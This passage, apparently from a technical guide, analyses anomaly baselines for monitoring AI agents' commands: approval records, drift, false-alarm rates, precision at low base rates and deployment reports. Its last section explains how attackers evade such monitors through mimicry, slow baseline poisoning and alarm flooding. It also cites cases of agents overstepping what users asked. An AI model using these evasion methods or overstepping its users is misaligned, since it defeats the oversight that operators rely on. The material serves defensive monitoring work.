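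Many people say they don't read permission requests closely. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The true share of careful readers may be lower, since people tend to describe their own habits favourably. Even careful reading may not reveal what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

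In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said this of unexpected requests. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the first approval of an unusual command, but it is a problem for a baseline that relies on frequency. Such a baseline gives the most weight to commands that people have approved hundreds of times, which are probably the ones they read least. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who can read each request when there are only five, but is likely to keep clicking by the three-hundredth routine approval.

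The premise about context fails most clearly for deletions. When the developer approved `dropdb old-test`, the software may have stored the template `dropdb {database}`. Approval to delete one database then counts as evidence for deleting any database. Saved permissions have a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue by silently widening what the user trusts.

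A language model can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but hadn't mentioned overwriting the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. Nine misses are too few to show how common each cause is, but they show that consent is hard to judge even with the user's messages, which a baseline that stores only commands doesn't have.

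Context matters less for facts that stay true from one task to the next. If the company owns `store.company.example` today, it will probably own it tomorrow, so ten approved backups to that address are decent evidence that it belongs to the company. They are poor evidence that the agent should make an eleventh backup in the middle of an unrelated task.

Harmful commands can get through manual approval and into the record without any attacker planning it, so the record can't be assumed to be clean. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode ones. A language model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are much worse than average, so these figures don't measure how common such harm is overall.

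A few harmful commands hardly affect a pattern with 5,000 examples but can quickly change a rare one. The eleventh backup scored 13.3 bits on frequency, above the threshold of 12. If the developer approves it by habit, the next backup to that address scores 12.3. After a second careless approval, the score falls to 11.7 and the software no longer flags the command.

Approvals are therefore good evidence of what is normal, weaker evidence of what someone authorised, and poor evidence of what is safe. The company can improve this evidence by having someone review a sample of approved commands afterwards and giving the reviewed commands more weight. It should also keep the rejections. At a 97% approval rate, 10,000 approved commands come with about 300 rejected ones, which may be the only examples the company has of what its users don't want. A user who rejects a command may object to that command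 alone or to the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users state which. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

### Whose history to use

The agent's own history is the most specific standard, because it reflects the agent's job, model and tools. It is also the shortest record, and it can make a bad habit look normal.

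The user's history can show which systems the user has access to. It is a poor guide to how the agent will work because, as Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes, an agent may use systems that its user never opens. The organisation's history is much larger and is most useful for judging destinations. An address that no agent or employee has contacted is more suspicious than one that is new to a single agent. But commands that are routine for a database administrator's agent shouldn't look routine for a customer support agent just because both belong to the same company.

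Comparing an agent with others that do the same job avoids some of this. *ProvAgent* (2026) applies the idea to the parts of a computer system rather than to AI agents. A language model compares a suspicious item with the most similar one on record and with harmless items that have the same label. It is told to treat a difference as an anomaly only if the differing behaviour is itself suspicious. This rule seems sensible for agents too, since one support agent may behave differently because its customers make the oddest requests. The comparison fails if most of the agents go wrong together. If a hostile web page hijacks 30 of 40 support agents in one morning, the hijacked behaviour becomes the group's norm, unless the software compares the agents only with records from earlier days.

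A company can also combine an agent's own history with the group's. Suppose a kind of command occurred *c* times among the agent's *N* commands and makes up a share *q* of the group's. The estimated probability is

*p* = (*c* + *m* × *q*) / (*N* + *m*)

where *m* is the number of the agent's own commands that the group's history should count for. Take *m* = 100 and a new agent with 20 commands, none of them backups. If one in 1,000 of the group's commands is a backup to company storage, the agent's first such backup scores 10.2 bits. If the share for the strange address is only one in a million, a backup there scores 20.2. With the agent's own 20 commands and add-one smoothing over six kinds, both would score 4.7 bits, so the software couldn't tell them apart. Once the agent has 10,000 commands, the group's 100 hardly matter.

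### Are agents more predictable than people?

An agent will probably behave more regularly than a person, because it can run the same model with the same instructions every day and doesn't get tired or take leave. Help Net Security describes an authorised user of a healthcare organisation's systems who logged in several times over three months and then might not return for six months or a year. Such a long absence can trigger an alert even though nothing is wrong.

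However, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different commands. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this by giving six models the same 19 tasks ten times each (1,140 traces). The tasks involved simulated tools for email, calendars and similar work, which always returned the same output for the same input.

Yagubyan first measured how similar the order of tools was in each pair of runs. The measure counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, "edit, test, commit" and "edit, test, test, commit" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The average across the study was 0.87.

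The arguments were less consistent, averaging 0.69. This measure divides the number of arguments that two calls share by the number of different arguments in both. If two emails have the same recipient and subject but different text, they share two arguments out of four, which gives 0.5. A value of 0.69 can therefore come from fairly small changes in wording. Steps where two runs used different tools scored zero, which also lowered the average.

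Vague requests made agents less predictable. Argument consistency was 0.52 for tasks such as "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for the others. Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether the agent completed its task. But it can still matter for security, since the backup's destination is an argument. The paper also suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there. This could detect failing tasks with little computation, but it would miss an attack from a web page the agent reads at step ten.

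Mehta (2026) found in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that four models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences when they answered the same question ten times. The agents had only three tools, for searching, retrieving a text and giving an answer. Mehta also ran the models on 50 coding tasks with unrestricted shell commands. The standard deviation of the number of steps ranged from 17.7% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

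Neither study included people, so neither shows whether agents are more or less predictable than employees. Both repeated identical tasks, whereas a working agent gets a different bug or customer each time. Newer models may also behave differently. The measurements support the modest claim that an agent's choice of tools is fairly stable when a clear task comes up again. *AgentSpy* gives this some support, since its summaries of commands, files and hosts distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. A baseline for each type of task would make better use of this regularity than one for everything the agent does.

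### What security teams report

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey on baselines of AI agents' normal behaviour in November 2026. According to IT Brew, it covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security reports that nearly half called their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Few gave answers in between, which may mean that respondents interpreted "baseline" differently.

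About 76% of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for user logins, and roughly half said they kept them for AI agents. The most common obstacles to expanding the practice were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. An executive at Abnormal AI told IT Brew that many organisations don't have a proper inventory of their agents. Without one, it is hard to know which agent's behaviour a baseline describes.

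The survey's sponsor benefits from the impression that agent baselines are important and difficult. The survey also measured opinions, not whether any organisation's baseline could detect an attack. It is still useful evidence that confidence varies widely among people who work with these systems.

### The learning period

A new agent has no history of its own, so NabaOS gives each one a 24-hour learning period, during which its monitor records activity without raising alerts. The stated reason for this length is that most agents follow a daily pattern, such as checking email in the morning and writing a summary in the evening. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data for two to four weeks. The two periods serve different purposes, since NabaOS mainly learns which paths, domains and tools an agent uses and how often it acts, while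 AWS wants stable measurements of, for example, task completion and how often the agent hands a case to a person.

The main risk of a short learning period is missing infrequent work. The table gives the chance that a job with a fixed schedule runs at least once during a learning period that starts on a random day.

| Job runs every | 24 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
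| 7 days | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 3% | 47% | 93% |
| 91 days | 1% | 15% | 31% |

Even a four-week learning period would usually miss a quarterly certificate renewal. NabaOS ends its learning period 24 hours after it creates the profile, so an agent set up on Friday evening and first used on Monday would finish learning with an almost empty baseline. An agent that exists for one short job will never complete any learning period, and the company can only compare it with similar agents. Help Net Security mentions AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A minimum number of commands or completed tasks would be a better condition for ending the learning period than time alone.

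NabaOS acknowledges that its anomaly detector misses attacks while it is learning. Its other checks have to catch them, including searches for known injection patterns and passwords, and fixed policies on what the agent may do. A company could also block network access to unknown addresses, give the new agent only test data, and require review of actions that can't be undone. Human review probably works best at this stage, although Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

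Another way to shorten the wait is to run the agent on typical tasks before it starts work. Yagubyan recommends running each type of task several times to establish a reference sequence of tools. These traces come from a controlled setting, so they are less likely to contain attacks. However, real tools return more varied results, and the agent may behave less consistently with them.

### Updating the baseline

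An agent's normal behaviour drifts as its work changes. New tasks alter the mix of commands, for example when a coding agent that has mostly fixed bugs starts moving databases. New tools introduce commands with no history. A new model can change how the agent does the same work. In Mehta's coding tests, all four models used the same simple software on the same tasks, but GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.8. Almost every Gemini session could look abnormally long against a baseline learned from GPT-5.

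The company has three main ways to handle drift. It can freeze the baseline, use a sliding window that includes only recent commands, or gradually reduce each command's weight. The table compares a 28-day window with a weight that halves every 14 days.

| Age of the approved command | Frozen, if learned before the freeze | 28-day window | Halving every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
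| 14 days | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 56 days | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 365 days | 1 | 0 | Almost 0 |

A frozen baseline still includes last year's backup test, but it never adds new work and, according to AWS, will eventually flag every day as anomalous. A window of recent actions adapts, but a routine disappears from it all at once when its last example becomes too old. Gradual forgetting avoids that sudden loss, although a yearly job still fades long before it is due again. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or more for stable ones. For rare routines, the company could keep a separate list that somebody reviews and that doesn't expire.

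The speed at which a baseline adds new behaviour matters as much as the speed at which it drops old behaviour. In NabaOS, using a tool or path once adds it to the known set, and later uses don't trigger the novelty alert. This reduces repeated alerts, but a harmful destination would apparently also become known after a single warning, even if nobody had read the warning. Requiring a person to review sensitive destinations before adding them would be slower but safer.

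Updating the baseline can also hide slow change. Suppose the number of an agent's outside connections grows by 5% a week. Comparing each week only with the previous one never shows an increase of more than 5%, but after 26 weeks the agent makes about 3.6 times as many connections as at the start. An attacker could cause such a shift deliberately. Comparing the current baseline with a frozen earlier copy every month would reveal the shift, and a person could then decide whether the agent's work explains it.

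Relearning from scratch makes sense when the old record no longer describes the same agent, for example after the company replaces the model or gives the agent a different job. It is also necessary if investigators find harmful activity in the baseline and can't separate it from the rest. A window or gradual forgetting can handle a gradual change in the mix of tasks without discarding the whole record. AWS recommends showing anomalies on the same dashboard as model and configuration changes, so that a team can see whether a sudden shift began with an update.

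When the model changes, the company can keep some of its record. It should measure the usual session length and command order again, because they depend heavily on the model. But its ownership of `store.company.example` doesn't depend on the model, and if it discards that fact too, the next ordinary backup will look as strange as the eleventh one did.

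## Catching more attacks against raising more false alarms

All of these methods produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless commands. Suppose the company has grown, and its agents now run 1,000,000 commands a day, 10 of them harmful. The company tries a hypothetical detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful commands caught | False alarms a day |
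|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 1,000 |
| High | 40% | 0.01% | 4 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches three more harmful commands and adds 900 false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. Lowering it one more step catches another two and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 4,500 for each. The number of false alarms per extra catch usually rises as the threshold falls, because the remaining attacks look most like ordinary work.

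### How AUROC can favour the wrong detector

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. The area covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. For this company, even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms a day, so almost all of the area comes from thresholds the company could never use.

If a detector outputs only yes or no, its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at its one real operating point. The area under the curve is (1 + *d* − *f*)/2, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate.

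| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC | Detection rate if the false-positive rate must be 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 60% |
| B | 95% | 10% | 0.925 | About 1% |

Detector A is far more useful here, even though Detector B has a much higher AUROC. Detector B raises 100,000 false alarms a day, and the only way to bring them down to 1,000 is to keep one alarm in a hundred at random, which discards 99% of the attacks it caught. To show this difference, a paper has to report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate.

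AUROC also stays the same whether attacks make up half of all commands or one in 100,000, even though a far smaller share of alarms are real in the second case.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of commands that are harmful. A share *b* × *d* of all commands is then both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* is harmless and flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

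precision = *b d* / (*b d* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. At the low threshold, *b* is 0.00001, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, so precision is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999), or about 0.09%. The company would get nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, it could improve precision only by cutting the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
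|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

A perfect detection rate would hardly help. In the first row it would add one true alarm and raise precision from 0.09% to 0.10%.

The alarm is still informative, since a harmful command is 90 times as likely as a harmless one to set it off. An alarm raises the chance that a command is harmful from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100, so the command is still almost certainly harmless.

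Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and expanded it the next year in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. His example was a small site with a couple of dozen users, which might produce 1,000,000 audit records a day and have two attempted intrusions that leave ten records each. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, precision is only 66% at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision at the lower false-positive rate is 58%.

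Axelsson thought operators would start to ignore a detector well before that point. Research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most would stop trusting a device if even half of its alarms were false, though nobody had tested this in computer security. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, the two anomaly detectors among them had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

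He acknowledged as a weakness that the argument depends on what counts as one case. Suppose the company's million commands belong to 10,000 sessions of 100 commands, and the ten harmful commands are in ten different sessions. One session in 1,000 is then an attack, and a detector that catches 90% of those sessions with a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 8% instead of 0.09%. However, a rate of 1% per session is much harder to achieve than 1% per command. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of commands independently, about 63% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false alarm. Readers can therefore learn little from a false-positive rate unless they know whether it is per command, per session or per day.

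### When half of the test cases are attacks

Most published tests contain a far higher share of attacks than a company would see. In the TraceAegis test of a hospital agent, for example, half the traces were normal and half were abnormal. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.967, a detection rate of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.965 with the DeepSeek-V3 model, which is enough to confirm the even split.

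If *a* is the share of test traces that are abnormal, the missed ones make up 0.037*a* of the test. The false alarms make up *a* × 0.963 × 0.033/0.967, or about 0.033*a*. The two add up to the error rate of 0.035, so *a* is about 0.50. The system therefore flagged about 3.3% of the benign traces, or ten in 300. Both results are inferred from rounded figures, which could move *a* by one or two percentage points.

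If one session in 10,000 is an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 0.3% instead of 96.7%, and an analyst would read roughly 340 alarms for each real attack.

A balanced test can also rank detectors in the wrong order. In the purchasing scenario, TraceAegis had a higher F1 score with GPT-OSS (0.936) than with Gemini (0.922). But by the same kind of calculation, it flagged about 6% of benign traces with GPT-OSS and about 1% with Gemini. At one attack in 10,000 sessions, the Gemini version would have more than five times the precision, though it would catch 86% of attacks instead of 93%. Most companies would probably prefer the Gemini version.

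The test is also too small to show whether TraceAegis could meet a strict limit. With ten false alarms in 300 traces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 6%. Even a detector with no false alarms in 300 traces could have a true rate of 1%, because the upper limit with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of harmless cases. To show a rate below 0.0009%, the company would need more than 330,000 harmless commands in a row without a false alarm, though harmless commands are the only kind of data it has plenty of.

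### Six detectors on the same command histories

The classic comparison of methods for shell commands had a more realistic proportion of intruder commands to normal ones. For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues collected 15,000 Unix commands from each of about 70 people. They recorded only command names because the arguments raised privacy concerns. They chose 50 people as targets and used the others as intruders, inserting stretches of the intruders' commands into the targets' histories.

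Each target's first 5,000 commands served as the baseline. The researchers divided the next 10,000 into blocks of 100, each either all genuine or all from an intruder. An intruder had a 1% chance of appearing in the next block and, once there, an 80% chance of staying for another. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up 4.74% of the test data. Nobody analysing the data knew where the intrusions were.

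The precision column below follows from that share and the two published error rates.

| Method | What raises the score | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among others | 1.4% | 39.4% | 58% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unfamiliar steps from one command to the next | 6.7% | 69.3% | 34% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | A poor fit with longer sequences, or with frequencies if many commands are rare | 3.2% | 49.3% | 43% |
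| Compression | New commands that compress badly when added to the old ones | 5.0% | 34.2% | 25% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands unlike any past run | 3.7% | 36.8% | 33% |
| IPAM | Next commands that are not among the four most expected | 2.7% | 41.1% | 43% |

Each row of the table uses a different threshold, so the table doesn't show which method is best. When the researchers varied the thresholds, the uniqueness method was clearly best at false-positive rates between 1% and 5%. Below 0.5%, Sequence-Match and IPAM did better than the rest. A company that needs very few false alarms would therefore choose a different detector from one that can tolerate a rate of 3%, and a single AUROC for each method would not show this difference.

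None of the first four methods got its false-positive rate down to the 1% target. The uniqueness method set its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out parts of the training data, which should have given 1%, but it raised false alarms on 1.4% of the later blocks. Compression did worse, partly because it left any period with an alarm out of its baseline updates. The baseline therefore kept only the most ordinary data, the threshold fell, and normal variation began to look like an intrusion. A company should expect its own detector to exceed its target too, and should measure the false-positive rate again after the detector goes into use.

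Catching an intruder also took time. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the methods caught between 15% and 30% of intrusions by the end of the first block of 100 commands. After ten blocks, most had caught 40% to 50%, but an agent under an attacker's control may need only one command to do harm.

The experiment was deliberately difficult. The intruders were ordinary users doing their own work, and Schonlau and colleagues expected a real intruder to behave more strangely. But about one block in 21 came from an intruder, a very high base rate. At one in 10,000, the uniqueness method's precision would have been 0.3% instead of 58%.

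### Why good test results did not carry over

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why researchers kept publishing anomaly detectors based on machine learning when few organisations used them to defend networks. They thought machine learning was poorly suited to the task. It works best when it can compare a new case with examples of every category, such as spam and ordinary mail for a spam filter. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

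Errors also have unusually serious consequences. An online shop loses little if it recommends the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and one missed intrusion can do serious damage. Normal network traffic varies so much that a threshold tight enough to catch attacks will often flag unusual but harmless traffic too. Researchers had few realistic public datasets that could reveal this problem before deployment.

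Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap. A detector reports departures from the baseline, but its operator needs to know whether someone is attacking. They recommended targeting a narrow, clearly defined threat and finding out exactly what a detector responds to, even when its results look good. The classifier that scored 0.999 on AgentDrift partly because of the word "2026" is a recent example of what such an inspection can find.

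Operators can probably interpret alarms about agents more easily than alarms about network traffic, because an agent's software can log every command beside the user's request. But normal behaviour is probably harder to define for agents, because their legitimate work varies at least as much as network traffic does and changes when somebody types a new request.

### Harmless sessions that match an attack exactly

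*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how bad the semantic gap can be for agents. The attacks plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory. The agent later retrieves it and sends data to the attacker. If the log records each use of memory as a tool call, the trace shows a retrieval followed by a send. The retrieval came first in all 289 successful attacks, so a rule that flags this sequence would have caught them all.

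It would also have flagged much legitimate work, since an agent that looks up a colleague's address in its memory and then emails her leaves the same trace. In a test of 13 models with 4,160 trials, the false-positive rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. Even if one session in 100 were an attack, precision would be 3.85% at best. If one in 10,000 were an attack, it would be about 0.04% by the formula above.

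The rule still raised too many false alarms when it also checked the recipient. In one test, the recipient check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and combined with the sequence, it still flagged 45% of them. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter.

A classifier in the same preprint separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but all the sessions had been poisoned. A company that saw only the 0.99 could easily mistake it for a measure of how well the classifier tells attacks from ordinary work, which is a different task.

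Leong tested one fixed sequence, so the false-positive rates don't apply to baselines in general. A learned baseline would soon treat retrieving and then sending as normal, which would remove the false alarms but also let the attack through. The spread between the rates still suggests that a baseline's false-positive rate measured with one agent or model may not hold for another.

### What two companies report from use

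Snowflake, which sells cloud data services, had people review 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged. The detector uses language models to analyse whole sessions and has no baseline of past approvals, but the same base rates apply.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
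| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision in this group was therefore at least 3.4%, and would be 8% if every unresolved case turned out to be real. The authorised sessions included defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which use many of the same commands as an attack. The model's confidence did not reliably distinguish authorised sessions from unauthorised ones. To tell them apart, the reviewers needed to know who had set the objective and whether that person had the authority to.

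Snowflake doesn't present these results as the detector's accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sessions. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from the 610 without knowing how many harmless sessions the detector didn't flag. A precision of 3.4% could also be quite good if attacks are rare. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a flag would raise the odds that a session was harmful about 350 times.

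In another account of its system, Snowflake describes a trial on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff, in which the detector flagged three people. In one case, an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that resembled network mapping. In a separate trial with security testers, the detector found risky activity by every participant at first, but raised no alerts once it considered what each was authorised to test. The company now processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags under 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. Adding context about roles and permissions seems to have helped a great deal, though neither account measures how much.

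Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), in a conference talk titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, described how Salesforce reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading customers' prompts. A longer summary of the talk, with the same title (2026), explains that the software keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. It measures how many standard deviations a session is from each baseline, then combines the results. The measurements include how often an agent queries the database, how much of the data it takes, and whether it reads sensitive fields that agents rarely access.

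Using three levels can help because a single unusual score is often harmless. Suppose each level catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. A flag from one level then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. If the levels were independent, flags from all three would multiply the odds by 729,000, turning odds of 1 to 100,000 into about 7 to 1. The real gain must be smaller because the levels all measure the same session, and a legitimate export at the end of the quarter may be unusual for the user, the agent and the organisation at once. Requiring all three to agree would also reduce the detection rate, to about 73% if their misses were independent.

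Some of the reduction came from choosing better measurements. The team expected attackers to write complex database queries and built a complexity score, but dropped it because the agents write the queries themselves, and simple counts worked better. A new agent still produces extra alarms for about its first 14 days, and the summary recommends warning analysts so they don't lose trust in the system.

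### Why an alert count reveals nothing about misses

Fewer than 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million prompts is a rate below 0.002%, so even if every alert were false, there would be fewer than 30 false alarms a day. The summary describes the ratio of about 60,000 to 1 as a signal-to-noise ratio, but nobody has counted the real attacks, which are the signal. The ratio only compares prompts with alerts, and would be the same if 30 prompts a day were picked at random.

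Suppose 20 of the 30 alerts are real. The detector caught every attack if the platform had 20 that day but missed 99% of them if it had 2,000, and analysts would see the same 30 alerts either way. The team can also get any number of alerts by moving the threshold, and according to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, it does tune its detection to the alert volume it wants.

To estimate misses, someone has to check sessions that the detector didn't flag. Random checks are unbiased but inefficient. If one in 1,000,000 unflagged commands is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has about one chance in 1,000 of finding it. Snowflake had three language models read every session in its evaluation, including those the detector hadn't flagged, and had people review the cases where the models disagreed. This covers far more sessions, but an attack that all three models miss stays hidden, and Snowflake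 doesn't report how many misses it found.

The other method is to plant attacks and count how many the detector catches. Salesforce plans to have a red team attack agents in a controlled environment, and the detector must pass this test before the software can shut down customers' sessions automatically. Such a test measures the detection rate only for the kinds of attack the red team thought of. If the team also tunes the detector on those attacks, it needs a new set to measure the result.

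### Setting the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of alarms reviewers can read. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each alarm can read 80 in an eight-hour day. The company's high threshold produces 104 alarms a day, so it needs two reviewers. The medium threshold would need 13, and the low one about 125.

Alternatively, the company could rank each day's commands and have its two reviewers read the top 160. This keeps the workload constant, but the threshold then moves with the day's traffic. When a new project fills the top of the list with unfamiliar but harmless commands, an attack that would have been reviewed the day before can fall outside the top 160. The company should at least record the score of the 160th command each day, so that it can see when the threshold has moved.

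Capacity does not reflect what a miss would cost. If a false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time, the company can add up the daily cost of misses and false alarms. The table excludes the small cost of reviewing true alarms and assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful command they see.

| Threshold | Total if a miss costs $1,000 | Total if a miss costs $20,000 | Total if a miss costs $500,000 |
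|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $101,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Medium | $13,000 | $70,000 | $1,510,000 |
| High | $7,000 | $121,000 | $3,001,000 |

Each threshold is the cheapest in one column. Lowering the threshold from high to medium costs $9,000 in extra reviews and catches three more harmful commands, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than $3,000. Lowering it from medium to low costs another $90,000 and catches two more, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than $45,000.

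The assumption about reviewers is optimistic. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, and people who read thousands of false alarms are unlikely to do better. They would probably recognise fewer dangerous commands at the low threshold than at the high one, which is another reason to be wary of 10,000 alarms a day.

The response to an alarm matters too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting allows more evidence to accumulate, and a second independent alarm of the same strength would raise the company's odds of a real attack from about 1:1,100 to about 1:12. This is sensible when an agent is reading more files than usual, but it can't stop a backup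 that will reach a stranger's server in seconds.

This is a reason to set separate thresholds according to how much harm a command could do. Suppose 10,000 of the company's daily commands either send data outside or do something irreversible, and these include six of the ten harmful commands. The company uses the low threshold for these 10,000 and the high threshold for the rest. If the detector performs equally well on both groups, the results are as follows.

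| Group | Commands | Harmful | Threshold | Caught on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends data out or cannot be undone | 10,000 | 6 | Low | 5.4 | 100 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 4 | High | 1.6 | 99 |

The company catches seven harmful commands with 199 false alarms. Applying the medium threshold to every command would also catch seven, but with 1,000 false alarms. The company raises fewer false alarms because harmful commands are more common in the first group (about one in 1,700) than in the second (one in almost 250,000).

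The false-positive rate in the first group could be well above 1%, though, because risky commands tend to be rare and a baseline gives high scores to anything rare. The company can check this on its approved commands before it chooses the threshold. At a rate of 5%, the first group would produce about 500 false alarms a day, and two reviewers could no longer keep up. The software would also have to hold each of these commands until someone answered, whereas alarms in the second group can wait for an audit at the end of the day.

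## Attackers who imitate or shift normal behaviour

Most tests of these detectors use attacks that were not designed to look normal. An attacker who expects the company to compare commands with a baseline can try to evade detection in two ways. Mimicry keeps harmful activity within the baseline's patterns, for example by adding a back door through a routine file edit. Baseline poisoning shifts the baseline by adding records that pass as normal. For example, an attacker could increase an agent's outside connections by a few per cent a week.

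*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) places poisoning and mimicry in a wider classification of attacks. Poisoning interferes with a detector while it learns, and mimicry disguises the harmful activity itself. The paper also describes "red herring" attacks, which send junk that causes false alarms and may lead the operator to switch the detector off. Mimicry and poisoning need different defences, because a detector with a clean baseline can still miss mimicry, and detailed features don't help much once the attacker's records count as normal.

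### The argument from mimicry

The argument that a baseline can't stop a careful attacker has three premises:

1. The detector uses only certain features of a command or session.
2. Some harmful commands share those features with approved ones.
3. The attacker can keep to such commands.

If all three are true, the attacker can do harm without pushing the anomaly score above the threshold. David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed in 2002 that mimicry could defeat baselines of system calls. There is little evidence about whether it also defeats baselines of agents' behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found only one that tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Their own experiments also assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt. Most published detection rates therefore probably overstate how often a detector would catch an attacker who tries to blend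 in.

The premise about features is true of every detector, but the company can choose richer features. Sometimes this only means logging more. Leong compared two ways of giving an agent its stored memories. When GPT-4.1 fetched them with a tool, the log showed a retrieval before the harmful send in all 80 successful attacks. When the surrounding software put the memories into the model's input, the log showed no retrieval in any of 141 successful attacks. That zero isn't a measured rate of evasion, because the software made no tool call for the log to record. The log may still show the send and its destination. Leong notes that standard logging conventions already have an entry type for retrievals by the surrounding software, so a company can close this gap by recording them.

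Checks on effects weaken the second premise, because two commands that look alike can affect the company's systems differently. After a file edit, the software can test whether the product now accepts a login that it should reject. After a change to a shared folder, it can list who has gained access. These checks detect the harm itself, which the attacker can't avoid causing if it is the goal. However, some effects appear only after the damage, and judging others requires facts from outside the system. If an agent emails a file to someone, the software can trace where it went but may be unable to determine whether the recipient is entitled to it.

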